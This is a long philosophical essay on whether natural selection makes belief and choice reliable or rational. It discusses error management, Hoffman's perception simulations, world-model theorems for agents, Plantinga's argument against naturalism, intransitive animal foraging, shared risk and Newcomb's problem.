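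Logic raises the problem in a purer form, because nobody can see or touch the fact that an argument is valid. In *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* (2010), Joshua Schechter asks how we come to be reliable about something so objective. He separates the question of how our capacity for deductive reasoning works, such that it is reliable, from the question of how we came to have a reliable capacity rather than an unreliable one. He argues that appealing to a faculty of rational insight answers neither question unless someone can explain why that faculty gets things right.

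Natural selection is an obvious candidate for answering the second question. Suppose two people both believe that if there are fresh tracks at the water hole, a lion is near, and both see fresh tracks. One concludes that a lion is near and leaves. The other concludes that no lion is near and stays. Her invalid rule has led from true premises to a false conclusion, and that mistake could get her killed. Selection can therefore fit our reasoning to the laws of logic. One might object that those laws hold in every possible environment and so can't affect what happens in any of them, but selection requires differences among reasoners, not among laws.

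Schechter defends this general approach in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* (2013) and concludes that there is no general reason to think such an explanation must fail. The explanation starts from the assumption that some ways of reasoning lead from truth to truth and others do not, and then describes how human beings might have come to use the ones that do. Because it assumes this difference, it does not make the rules correct. It also does not justify logic, since a biologist has to reason logically to give it.

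## Whether selection favours reasoning that reaches the truth

Someone who treats a procedure's history as evidence that it is rational has to show that selection keeps rational procedures more often than irrational ones. The usual argument for this is one that Stich pieced together from hints by Daniel Dennett. Dennett had asked whether we could understand creatures on another planet by assuming that they had the beliefs and desires they ought to have. He answered that we could, provided we had reason to think that natural selection had been at work there. Stich filled in the steps:

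1. Natural selection favours strategies of inference that generally yield true beliefs, because an animal with a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones copes better with its environment than its rivals do.
2. A strategy that generally yields true beliefs is rational.
3. Natural selection therefore favours rational strategies.

If this is right about Martians, it is right about human beings too, and psychologists who report widespread irrationality must have misread their results.

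The first premise allows for exceptions, and it is most plausible for simple induction, since, as Quine remarked, creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before they breed. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, held that every reasonable expectation depends on a resemblance between circumstances, together with our tendency to expect similar causes to have similar effects. But any two berries resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. A creature that grouped berries by colour and smell might learn something useful from a stomach ache, but one that grouped them by the hour it found them would not. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, so far as it fits the regularities of nature and makes our primitive inductions succeed. He adds that it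 changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards further removed from an animal's point of view.

"Inveterately" is a strong word, though. A creature that was wrong about everything would soon die, but it doesn't follow that a creature that was usually wrong about one kind of thing would die too.

### Two animals and two premises

Stich uses Garcia's rats to argue against the first premise. If his guess about what makes wild rats ill is right, selection preserved a strategy that usually produces false beliefs. His argument requires only that selection could produce such a strategy, whether or not the guess is right.

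A single strategy can't refute a premise about what selection favours on the whole. A defender could call the rats an exception, and point out that they also have to be right about where the burrow is. But the rats are an exception because one kind of mistake harms them much more than the other, and that is common in the life of any animal that can be poisoned, eaten or hurt in a fall. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that such exceptions, taken together, don't refute the premise.

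Stich uses his other example, which he takes from the biologist John Alcock, against the second premise. A certain species of toad learns in one trial not to eat a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing metal pellets that someone rolls past it until it is too full to jump. Stich loosely describes the toad as inferring each time that a bland pellet is good to eat. This inference generally yields true beliefs in the toad's normal life, but he is inclined to say that it is the wrong one to use on pellets.

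Stich has some sympathy with people who say they have no idea what would be rational for a toad, so he also gives a human case. He quotes Nisbett and Ross's account of the Azande remedy. They say that people also expect great events to have great causes and complex events to have complex causes. Stich thinks that even if matching causes to effects by resemblance once served hunter-gatherers well, it is out of place in an inquiry into the causes of cancer.

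A reliabilist can accept everything Stich says about the pellets, since the toad's strategy is reliable in a pond but not in an experiment. The second premise can then be kept if it specifies the environment, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that selection favours strategies that are rational where they evolved. That conclusion doesn't defend human reasoning against the psychologists' findings, because they tested university students on problems with cards and percentages, not in the conditions where human reasoning evolved.

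### The arithmetic of cautious error

Caution like the rats' can benefit an animal even when the danger is slight. If an animal loses 1 unit by avoiding food needlessly and 99 units by being poisoned, avoidance is better whenever the chance of poison is above 1 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, an animal that avoids the food on 100 occasions does so needlessly on 95 of them and loses 95 units. An animal that assumes the food is harmless is right on 95 of the 100 occasions but loses 5 × 99 = 495 units.

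Psychologists call this idea error management. McKay and Efferson (2010) give the general rule in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. If the worse mistake is z times as harmful as the other, the safe option is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + z). This threshold is 50 percent when the two mistakes are equally harmful, 20 percent when one is four times as harmful, and 10 percent when it is nine times as harmful. Most of the fall therefore comes from fairly small differences in harm, so caution can benefit an animal even when the danger is much less serious than death. An animal that chooses erratically needs a somewhat stronger suspicion of danger before it reliably takes the safe option.

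This caution does not require a false belief. An animal that puts the chance of poison at exactly 5 percent and avoids the food loses the same 95 units as one that is convinced the food is deadly. McKay and Efferson complain that writers on error management often confuse a bias in behaviour with a bias in belief. They count a belief as biased in the interesting sense only if it departs systematically from what the evidence and the rules of probability support. They argue that selection for cautious behaviour alone gives no reason to expect such biased beliefs, and that the behaviour follows from ordinary expected utility theory.

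Accurate beliefs also have an advantage when the danger varies. Suppose one suspect plant is poisonous 5 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent. Given 100 chances to eat each, an animal that believes both are deadly avoids both and loses 95 + 99.5 = 194.5 units. An animal that knows the true risks avoids the first plant, eats the second, and loses 95 + 49.5 = 144.5 units.

The argument that selection favoured some false beliefs therefore needs a further assumption, that something prevented selection from producing accurate ones. For example, the brain tissue needed for accurate estimates might require too many resources. McKay and Efferson discuss people's estimates of when an approaching source of sound will arrive. It is best to estimate the time correctly and get ready early, but if correct estimates are not available, an estimate that is too early is safer than one that is too late.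 Similarly, the timid hunter's overestimate of his chances is useful only as long as nothing can be done about his timidity. Johnson (2013) reviews studies from several disciplines and tries to explain why humans would have needed to evolve biases in order to behave adaptively. If McKay and Efferson are right, humans would have needed biases only where there was such a constraint.

Such constraints may well exist, but McKay and Efferson point out that they are hard to reconcile with the view, popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many separate mechanisms. Selection could presumably improve one mechanism without making the others worse.

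It is also hard to show by experiment that a belief is biased. In a 2009 study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, people searched for fruit and other resources in a computer game and guessed after each turn whether the next would be a hit. They guessed as if hits came in clumps, although the sequence was as random as a series of coin tosses, and they didn't improve with practice. Both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so caution can't explain the guesses. But McKay and Efferson observe that every way of guessing coin tosses scores the same on average, so someone who knew the sequence was random would have lost nothing by guessing in clumps.

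This weakens Stich's argument. He is right that selection could produce a rule that is usually wrong, but the advantage of caution makes such a rule likely only if the organism couldn't estimate the risks accurately. That seems plausible for a rat's beliefs about poison, but it is harder to assume for a species that can keep count of who fell ill after eating what.

### Perceiving what is useful

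The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, with Chetan Prakash and other colleagues, has defended a more radical claim about perception, which they call "fitness beats truth". In computer simulations from 2010, Hoffman and two co-authors had artificial creatures compete for territories that held different amounts of a resource. Some creatures perceived the amounts, while others perceived only how much good a territory would do them. In many of the runs, the creatures that perceived only the benefit drove the others to extinction.

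An invented example shows how this can happen. Pools of water have one of four salt levels, all equally common. The two middle levels are healthy to drink and worth 10 units, while the lowest and highest are unhealthy and worth nothing. A creature compares two pools and drinks from one, but it can see only two colours. If the colours stand for "less salt" and "more salt", half the pools of each colour are healthy, so colour doesn't help it choose and it gets 5 units on average. If they stand for "healthy" and "unhealthy", the creature can't tell which pool is saltier, but it gets 10 units unless both pools are unhealthy, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average rises to 7.5.

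In 2021 Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues added a theorem comparing a "truth" strategy, which works out the most probable state of the world and acts on that, with a "fitness-only" strategy, which acts on the average payoff of each option. If every way of assigning payoffs to states is equally likely, the chance that the fitness-only strategy does better is at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of different perceptions the creature can have. This minimum is 78 percent for 10 perceptions and 98 percent for 100.

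The theorem gives less reason to distrust perception than the slogan suggests, because the truth strategy discards information. A creature using it treats a food that is 95 percent likely to be harmless as simply harmless, and eats it. A creature that also considered the 5 percent risk and the harm of poisoning would avoid the food, as the fitness-only strategy does. The losing strategy is therefore a bad decision rule, and McKay and Efferson's point about accurate belief and cautious action applies again. The theorem also treats all assignments of payoffs as equally likely, which is questionable because in nature similar amounts of water or salt tend to have similar effects.

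Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that the earlier simulations gave each creature only one use for what it perceived. People may want a stick for firewood or as a weapon, but it looks the same to them either way. In Berke's simulations, perception had to serve several independent goals without adjusting to the current one. As the number of goals rose, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate.

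The pools illustrate this as well. Suppose the creature also cures meat, which needs water from one of the two saltiest levels. A creature that sees only "healthy" and "unhealthy" still averages 7.5 units when it drinks, but only 5 when it cures meat, because half the pools of each colour are salty enough. A creature that sees all four levels averages 7.5 at both tasks. Perceiving more colours may take more resources, but it becomes more worthwhile with every further use for salt water.

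Berke's result depends on perception staying fixed when the creature's needs change. If the same colour marked healthy pools when the creature was thirsty and salty pools when it had meat to cure, two colours would again be enough. Human vision doesn't seem to work like that. The result concerns how much information perception preserves, not whether experience resembles the world. A creature that perceived the four levels as four unrelated smells would do just as well in the example, although the order of the levels would begin to matter once it had to place a fifth among them.

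### What an agent with many goals has to learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents of any kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions, each of which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching the door and then the window, or a choice between several series. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving each goal with up to n steps must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

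Anyone who knows what such an agent would do for each goal can work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the estimate will be wrong by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a result happens half the time and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.075 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps and at most about 0.024 when it can handle goals of 1,001.

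The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70 percent of the time. The robot must choose between two goals, getting more than k openings in 100 pushes or getting k or fewer, and its first move commits it to one of them. A perfect robot will choose "more than k" when k is 69 or less, and "k or fewer" when k is 70 or more. An observer can tell from where it switches that the door opens about 70 percent of the time, without looking inside the robot. A robot that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has an error.

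The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent became so capable and doesn't require coherent preferences, but the agent must have goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only ever aims at the immediate result of its next action, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices, so it needs no model. A toad that snaps at any small moving thing may be close to that case.

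Other assumptions matter less. The original proof required an agent that never chooses at random and sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments they can only partly observe. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

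"Model" is used in a minimal sense here. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use the term for many things, and a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An agent could meet the conditions without having anything a philosopher would call a belief.

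The theorem is also weakest for rare events. If a food is poisonous 1 percent of the time, the bound for an agent that handles 101 steps with a 10 percent failure rate is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of poisoning. The agent may therefore be capable in the required sense and still treat the food as perfectly safe. In the earlier calculation, avoidance became worthwhile at exactly 1 percent, so the theorem allows considerable error about the dangers that most interest Stich.

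This gives the first premise real support for common events and varied goals. If selection favoured animals that could achieve many different goals requiring many steps, it favoured animals whose behaviour carried accurate information about their surroundings. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain a good deal about the evolution of intelligence. An animal that must succeed at such tasks the first time, because failure would kill it, needs a model of its surroundings whether or not its social life is complicated. Biologists would have to determine how many species faced such demands.

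### Theories that were no use to our ancestors

Finding water and avoiding tigers take very different reasoning from physics. John Locke wrote in 1690, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that our faculties suit our preservation and the needs of life rather than a complete knowledge of things. In 1981 the philosopher Elliott Sober raised the issue for evolution. He asked how natural selection could have produced the mental operations that make science possible, when nobody theorised scientifically in the cave and it would not have helped them there. Sober thought evolutionary theory could explain this without any new principle, and he challenged people who saw a special difficulty to say what it was.

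In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, the philosopher David Papineau grants that evolution left us with quick ways of thinking that often go wrong in modern conditions, but he argues that people can correct them with two abilities that evolved for other purposes. The first is the ability to think about other minds. Between the ages of three and four, children begin to understand that if Sally's mother moves her sweets while Sally is out of the room, Sally will look for them in the wrong place. Anyone who understands this can tell a true belief from a false one, and can want to avoid having false beliefs. The second ability is working out means to an end. People who have both can look for methods that give true answers, and Papineau thinks that written records, bookkeeping and court procedure all came about in this way.

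On this account, accurate theorising is a by-product of selection. The account also helps explain why people do so badly in experiments on reasoning. Papineau observes that most of these experiments involve probabilities, a concept people have had only since 1654, although they have been able to pursue truth for at least 100,000 years.

Papineau's second stage is more speculative. Our ancestors may not have noticed that true beliefs help people get what they want. If so, a gene that made them want truth for its own sake would have spread, much as a desire for sex did among animals that knew nothing about reproduction. As evidence, he cites people's interest in the origin of the universe, which has no obvious practical use, though he allows that culture could explain it. He also cites the concept of knowledge. A man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden has wasted his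 time, but we still say that he knows how many there are, so knowledge seems to depend on reliability, regardless of effort or importance.

Some of Papineau's colleagues object that selection should have balanced truth against the resources needed to find it. He replies that evolution doesn't always produce the best design and may have produced a cruder desire for truth. That is possible, but one could say the same of almost any trait, and the first stage doesn't need it. If the first stage is right, our selection history is poor evidence for our scientific methods, because selection never tested them. The evidence for them comes from the comparisons people made when they looked for methods that worked.

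### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

In a letter of 1881, Charles Darwin wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind developed from the minds of lower animals could be trusted. Plantinga turned this doubt into an argument in 1993. Like Street's argument about reasons, it concerns what we can know if selection shaped our judgements, but its target is naturalism, the belief that there is no God or anything like God. Plantinga claims that if naturalism is true and human beings evolved, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution and sees this has a reason to distrust her faculties, and therefore every belief they produce, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.

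The crucial step is the claim that the probability is low. Selection acts on behaviour, so it can favour true beliefs only if their truth affects what an animal does. Plantinga thinks that if beliefs are events in the brain, the physical event may move the muscles without the content of the belief having any effect. Even if the content does affect behaviour, false beliefs can produce behaviour that helps an animal survive. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Because Paul runs away, he survives as well as someone who fears tigers.

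Paul's beliefs are tailored to a single occasion. If he wants to pet a puppy, he will also run away from it, unless he has a different false belief about puppies. If he wants to catch a goat, his beliefs about running will have to change again. A person with many goals would need a separate false belief matched to each one, while a few true beliefs about what running does would serve them all. Work by Berke and by Richens and colleagues gives this familiar reply some precise support.

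A defender of Plantinga might propose a more uniform error. Suppose a people believe that every object is under a spell. Their belief "That enchanted tiger is about to pounce" is false if nothing is enchanted, but it is as useful as the truth. This seems correct, and it limits what we can infer from selection. The useful part of the belief is accurate about the tiger, but selection had no means of removing the enchantment. We should expect evolved minds to be more reliable about tigers than about what the world is ultimately made of, which is the subject of both naturalism and theism.

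Branden Fitelson and Sober complained similarly in 1998 that reliability varies with the subject and that Plantinga lumps all our beliefs together. They also pointed out that he needed to show more than that false beliefs could be as useful as true ones. Selection works on the variants that actually arise, and he had given no reason to think that a mind like Paul's ever did. Plantinga has replied to critics that if each of a thousand beliefs had an even chance of being true, it would be extremely unlikely for three-quarters of them to be true. The chance is less than one in 10⁵⁰ if the beliefs are independent. But the critics object to the assumption of an even chance, and beliefs formed using the same pair of eyes are not independent.

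Evan Fales answered the point about the physical causes of behaviour by arguing that a brain state represents heat only if heat causes it. What a belief is about would then depend on its connection with the world, so our beliefs about everyday things could not easily be mostly false. This relies on a theory of meaning that Plantinga need not accept, so the question of how content could affect behaviour remains open. However, that question is about minds and brains, and a materialist would face it regardless of any view about evolution.

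Richard Otte objected that Plantinga leaves out other information we have about our faculties. For instance, astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, which would be strange if human reasoning were unreliable. Plantinga can answer that we check those predictions with the same faculties that are in question. This reply also applies to the argument from natural selection, because a naturalist who says that evolution made her mind reliable has relied on that mind to learn about evolution.

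Plantinga's own position is also circular. He thinks a believer has no such worry, because God would presumably want creatures made in his image to be capable of knowledge. But the believer relies on her own faculties to reach that conclusion. Many philosophers have found a similar fault in Descartes, who trusted clear and distinct ideas because God would not deceive him. Fitelson and Sober conclude that neither side can refute a doubt about all our faculties at once without assuming what is in question. Quine would not have tried to refute it, since he thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, that we identify and describe reality from within science, not from a philosophy prior to it.

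We can still learn something by using our faculties to check our faculties, because they can fail the check. Papineau notes that one method can discredit another when their results disagree, and that general knowledge can discredit a method without any test. His beliefs about causes, for example, give him reason to distrust newspaper astrology without a survey of failed horoscopes. Similarly, people who suspect that selection left them with an exaggerated fear of snakes can check how often snakes bite people.

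## Whether selection favours choices that decision theory condemns

Decision theorists condemn some patterns of choice whatever the chooser wants. The standard example is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a bird ranks three feeding places in this circular way and uses 1 unit of energy on each flight. If it flies from C to B, then to A, then back to C, it has used 3 units and is back where it started. A rival bird that stayed put would have more energy for raising young, so selection should apparently eliminate circular preferences.

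Ecologists have reasoned this way since the 1960s. In a founding paper of 1966, Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka predicted what a species would eat by asking what it would eat if it "acted in the most economical fashion" (quoted in Huneman and Martens, 2017, *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*). They treated such predictions as hypotheses to test. In Kacelnik's terms, the hope is that animals that maximise fitness will also choose as consistently as economists require.

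Even in theory, selection does not always maximise fitness. Suppose the healthiest animals in a population carry two different versions of a gene. When two of them mate, on average half of their young inherit two copies of the same version, so selection can never produce a population made up only of the healthiest type. Huneman and Martens see no puzzle in inconsistent choices by animals that are not maximising fitness. The cases where an animal seems to do well by choosing inconsistently are harder.

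### Inconsistent birds and worms

Economists also hold that a rational chooser ignores irrelevant alternatives. If a customer who prefers tea to coffee learns that the café also sells soup, she may order the soup, but she should not switch from tea to coffee.

Wild hummingbirds broke this rule in a field experiment. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered them three types of artificial flower, each holding 30 microlitres of sucrose solution on average. One type always held that amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. When only two types were present, the birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others. Adding the highly variable flower, their last choice of the three, made them prefer the slightly variable flower to the constant one.

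Other animals also choose inconsistently. Bateson (2002) mentions grey jays and honeybees whose choices between pairs of foods were circular, or intransitive. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments on nematodes, worms with tiny nervous systems. The worms preferred one chemical to another by about two to one, but when the researchers added a third chemical, which only about a tenth of the worms chose, the preference between the first two reversed. The researchers traced such effects to interactions inside single sensory neurons.

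Other experiments have found consistent choices, so these results don't show that inconsistency is the rule. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds that have chosen transitively when offered options in pairs. Male fruit flies choosing between females from ten inbred strains ranked all ten in a single order.

One explanation of the exceptions is that the experimenters overlooked a change in the animal's state. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) show that preferences need to be consistent only while the chooser's state stays the same. In their example, a diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. They also point out that animals, unlike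 people, cannot be told what the options are and have to learn by trying them. If one set of options provides more food than another during this learning, the animals will be less hungry when the test begins.

To test whether decoys affect choices by changing how hungry animals are, researchers gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter wait. The birds also learned about a decoy, a third option that gave less food per second of waiting. The decoy offered a fairly large meal in one treatment and a short wait in the other, and the birds ate more overall in the large-meal treatment. When the researchers used no decoys and simply fed the birds different amounts, the hungrier birds preferred the larger meal more strongly. Six birds trained with decoys also preferred it more strongly in the treatment where they ate less, though the difference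 fell just short of statistical significance. Six others received extra food to make up the difference in intake between treatments, and the researchers found no effect of the decoy on their choices.

Groups of six are small, so failing to find an effect in one of them is weak evidence on its own. But the three results fit together, and hunger explains them without any quirk of reasoning. Hunger is a less obvious explanation of Hurly and Oseen's result, because all their flowers provided the same amount on average. *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014) again found that adding a poor option changed the birds' preferences. Each bird's preference shifted towards the same option whichever decoy was present, but that option differed between birds. Neither energy intake nor the usual theory of decoys readily explained this.

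Huneman and Martens mention the suggestion that hummingbirds evolved to choose between two options at a time and handle three poorly. That seems doubtful for a bird that feeds in meadows, but there is better evidence elsewhere for the general idea that a rule can work well where it evolved and badly in unfamiliar conditions. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) found that starlings would accept a lower chance of food in exchange for learning early whether food was coming. The birds lost food by this choice because they could not use the information. A predator, however, can give up a chase if it learns early that its prey will escape, and the researchers calculated that the starlings' preference would bring in the most food if the birds could use the information in that way.

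### When the best forager chooses in a circle

A forager can also choose intransitively when its state stays the same and its surroundings are normal. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), using a model of an animal that obtains food as fast as possible. They assumed that foods take different times to eat, and that the foods available now indicate which will be available soon.

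Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods. A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B provides 8 units in 5 minutes, and C provides 18 units in 10 minutes. A and C disappear after a minute if the animal does not take them. B stays if it was there at the start, and otherwise never appears. Over 20 minutes, the best choices are:

- Between A and B, the animal should take B, because four helpings of B provide 32 units and A provides 20.
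- Between B and C, it should take C, because C followed by two helpings of B provides 34 units and B alone provides 32.
- Between A and C, it should take A, because C provides only 18 units and nothing is left to eat afterwards.

The animal therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It also breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives. When all three foods are present, it should take C and then B twice, so adding B makes it switch from A to C. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) had already derived intransitive choices from a different model, in which an option the animal is not using can still insure it against a run of bad luck.

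Huneman and Martens reply that this forager chooses consistently among the outcomes it actually gets. "C" names two different outcomes, 10 minutes of eating followed by nothing and 10 minutes of eating followed by B twice. The four possible outcomes are worth 34, 32, 20 and 18 units, and the animal always picks the most valuable one available. They compare this to an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but decides to stay at home when the acquaintance also offers him cocaine. The new option changes what he expects tea at that house to be like.

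This reply seems right about the model, but it can be abused. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that someone who takes an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday becomes consistent as soon as "apple on Monday" and "apple on Tuesday" count as different goods. If an observer can always add such labels, the requirement of consistency rules out nothing. McNamara's forager avoids this problem because its outcomes differ in calories. Similarly, Schuck-Paim and colleagues changed their starlings' state themselves and measured the effect, rather than just asserting that the state had changed. Nobody has yet found a comparable difference for the hummingbirds, so the claim that they are consistent remains unsupported.

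Berg and Gigerenzer would give up consistency as a standard of rationality. They describe a shopper with a long catalogue who looks only at the first and last items and takes the better of the two. Reordering the pages can make her choose b one day and a the next, although both items are in the catalogue each time. She saves hours of reading and may do quite well. Her rule is sensible, but the example doesn't show that consistency is worthless. If she could compare all the items instantly, she would have no reason to let her choice depend on the page order. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues that there is no one true theory of rationality to settle such disputes, and that scientists should assume transitivity when it suits the purpose of their model. This is good advice for choosing models, but it is less help in deciding whether the shopper made a mistake,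 which depends on what she wanted and how much time she had.

### Risks that a whole lineage shares

Risk raises a more serious difficulty, because relabelling the options does not always remove it. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes an animal that can have either 5 units of food for certain, or 9 units or 1 unit with equal probability. Both options average 5 units, but selection may favour the certain one for two independent reasons.

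One reason is that each extra unit of food may produce fewer extra young than the last. If the number of young were the square root of the amount of food, 5 units would produce 2.24 young, while the gamble would produce 3 or 1, an average of 2. An animal that maximises its expected number of young would then avoid the gamble. Okasha compares this to a professional gambler who accepts one copy of a book instead of tossing a coin for three copies or none. He declines the toss because he has no use for a second copy, not because he is afraid of risk.

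The other reason does not depend on diminishing returns, and it applies when bad luck strikes all the animals of one type together. Suppose each animal of a gambling type leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and an average of 0.5 in a dry one, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Each animal of a safe type leaves 1.5 offspring every year. The gamblers average more offspring per year, (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25, but the safe type grows faster in the long run because growth multiplies from year to year. Over one wet year and one dry year, the gamblers grow by a factor of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the safe type by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That is a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per year for the gamblers, compared with 1.5 for the safe type.

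After ten wet years and ten dry years, each gambler has about 1,000 descendants and each safe animal about 3,300. The gamblers can still be ahead if enough of the years are wet. The chance of this is about 41 percent after 20 years, about 22 percent after 200 and less than 1 percent after 2,000.

The outcome is different if each animal succeeds or fails independently, as it might when the danger is a predator rather than the weather. In a large population, about half the gamblers then succeed every year, so their numbers grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. After 20 years, each has about 11 million descendants on average. The economist Arthur Robson analysed both kinds of risk in 1996. Selection favours the type with the highest average number of offspring when risks are independent, as expected utility theory would suggest, but it favours the type with the highest long-run growth when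 a whole lineage shares the risk.

Both gambles give each gambler an even chance of 4 offspring or 0.5. Anyone who ranks options by the expected value of some function of her own number of offspring must therefore rank the two gambles equally. Selection favours the independent gamble over the safe option and the safe option over the shared gamble, an order that no such utility function can reproduce.

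If all risks were shared, a defender of expected utility could use the logarithm of the number of offspring as the utility, because the type with the highest average logarithm grows fastest. Huneman and Martens explain that this fails when an animal faces both shared and independent risks, because the correct formula averages over the independent risks first, then takes the logarithm, and then averages over the shared risks. Expected utility theory requires the value of an outcome to be separable from its probability, and in this formula it isn't. Okasha argues that evolution is more closely linked to the rival theories in which a person may care about risk itself as well as the value of each outcome, although several writers had claimed that it supports expected utility theory.

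A lineage in which 45 percent of members gamble each year would outgrow both pure types, including the safe one. It would multiply by 2.625 in wet years and 1.05 in dry ones, so its long-run growth would be √(2.625 × 1.05), or about 1.66.

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) examines lineages whose members choose at random. Suppose that birds can nest in a valley or on a ridge. In 75 percent of years, only the valley nests survive; in the rest, only the ridge nests do. A bird that always chooses the valley is right 75 percent of the time, which is the best it can do without a forecast. But if all its relatives do the same, the first bad year wipes them out, and they have less than a 6 percent chance of lasting ten years.

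Now suppose that each bird in a lineage chooses the valley with probability f, and that a surviving nest produces 3 young. The lineage multiplies by 3f in most years and by 3(1 − f) in the others, so its long-run growth per year is

3 × f^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25

This is 1.5 when f is 0.5, about 1.71 when f is 0.75, and about 1.56 when f is 0.9. It is highest when f is exactly 0.75, which is when the birds' choices match the frequency of the years. Selection has kept this rule even though each bird following it is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time, less often than it would be under a simpler rule.

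### When like meets like

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that selection can even spread a strictly dominated strategy, one that does worse than some other strategy no matter what others do. The rule against using such strategies is among the most widely accepted principles of choice.

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each can either help the other or refuse. If neither helps, each has 2 offspring. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases its partner's by 3. Two helpers therefore have 4 offspring each. If a helper meets a refuser, the helper has 1 and the refuser has 5. An animal has one more offspring by refusing, whatever its partner does.

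If half the population helps and pairs form at random, helpers average 2.5 young and refusers 3.5, so helping dies out. But animals often live near their relatives, who tend to behave as they do. Suppose 80 percent of meetings are with an animal of the same type. Helpers then average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 young, while refusers average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Helping spreads, although each helper would still have had more young by refusing. With these payoffs, helping spreads whenever a helper's probability of meeting a helper exceeds a refuser's by more than 1/3.

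Inclusive fitness, which counts benefits to relatives, can explain the helpers' behaviour, because a helper's partner is disproportionately likely to carry the same genes for helping. In this example the difference between the two chances is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the 3 young that the partner gains count as 1.8, more than the 1 that the helper gives up. Helping is therefore not a dominated strategy for an animal whose goal is to spread its genes, though it is still dominated for one that cares only about its own young.

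### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have argued for decades about Newcomb's problem, a human choice with a similar structure. In the version given in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), a person stands before a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and a closed box containing either a million dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has been right in 99 percent of earlier cases has already put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

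Evidential decision theorists hold that she should choose the action that would be the best news. If she takes only the closed box, it probably contains the million, and her expected winnings are 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. If she takes both, her expected winnings are 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. Causal decision theorists hold that she should consider only what her action brings about. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way she gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes than by taking only the closed one.

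In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires, and people who take both hardly ever do. Evidential theorists therefore ask causal theorists why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. The question should appeal to anyone who holds the performance view, because if players had offspring in proportion to their winnings, the descendants of people who take one box would soon outnumber everyone else. Skyrms also noticed a mathematical link between selection and evidential decision theory. When individuals tend to meet others who use the same strategy, a strategy's average number of offspring depends on whom its users tend to meet, just as an evidential theorist's calculation for each choice depends on what the predictor tends to have done when people make that choice.

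Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. The philosopher David Lewis argued that he and others who would take both boxes never had a chance at the million, because their closed box was already empty when they chose. A fair comparison would be between people facing the same boxes. When the closed box is full, people who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than those who take only the closed box.

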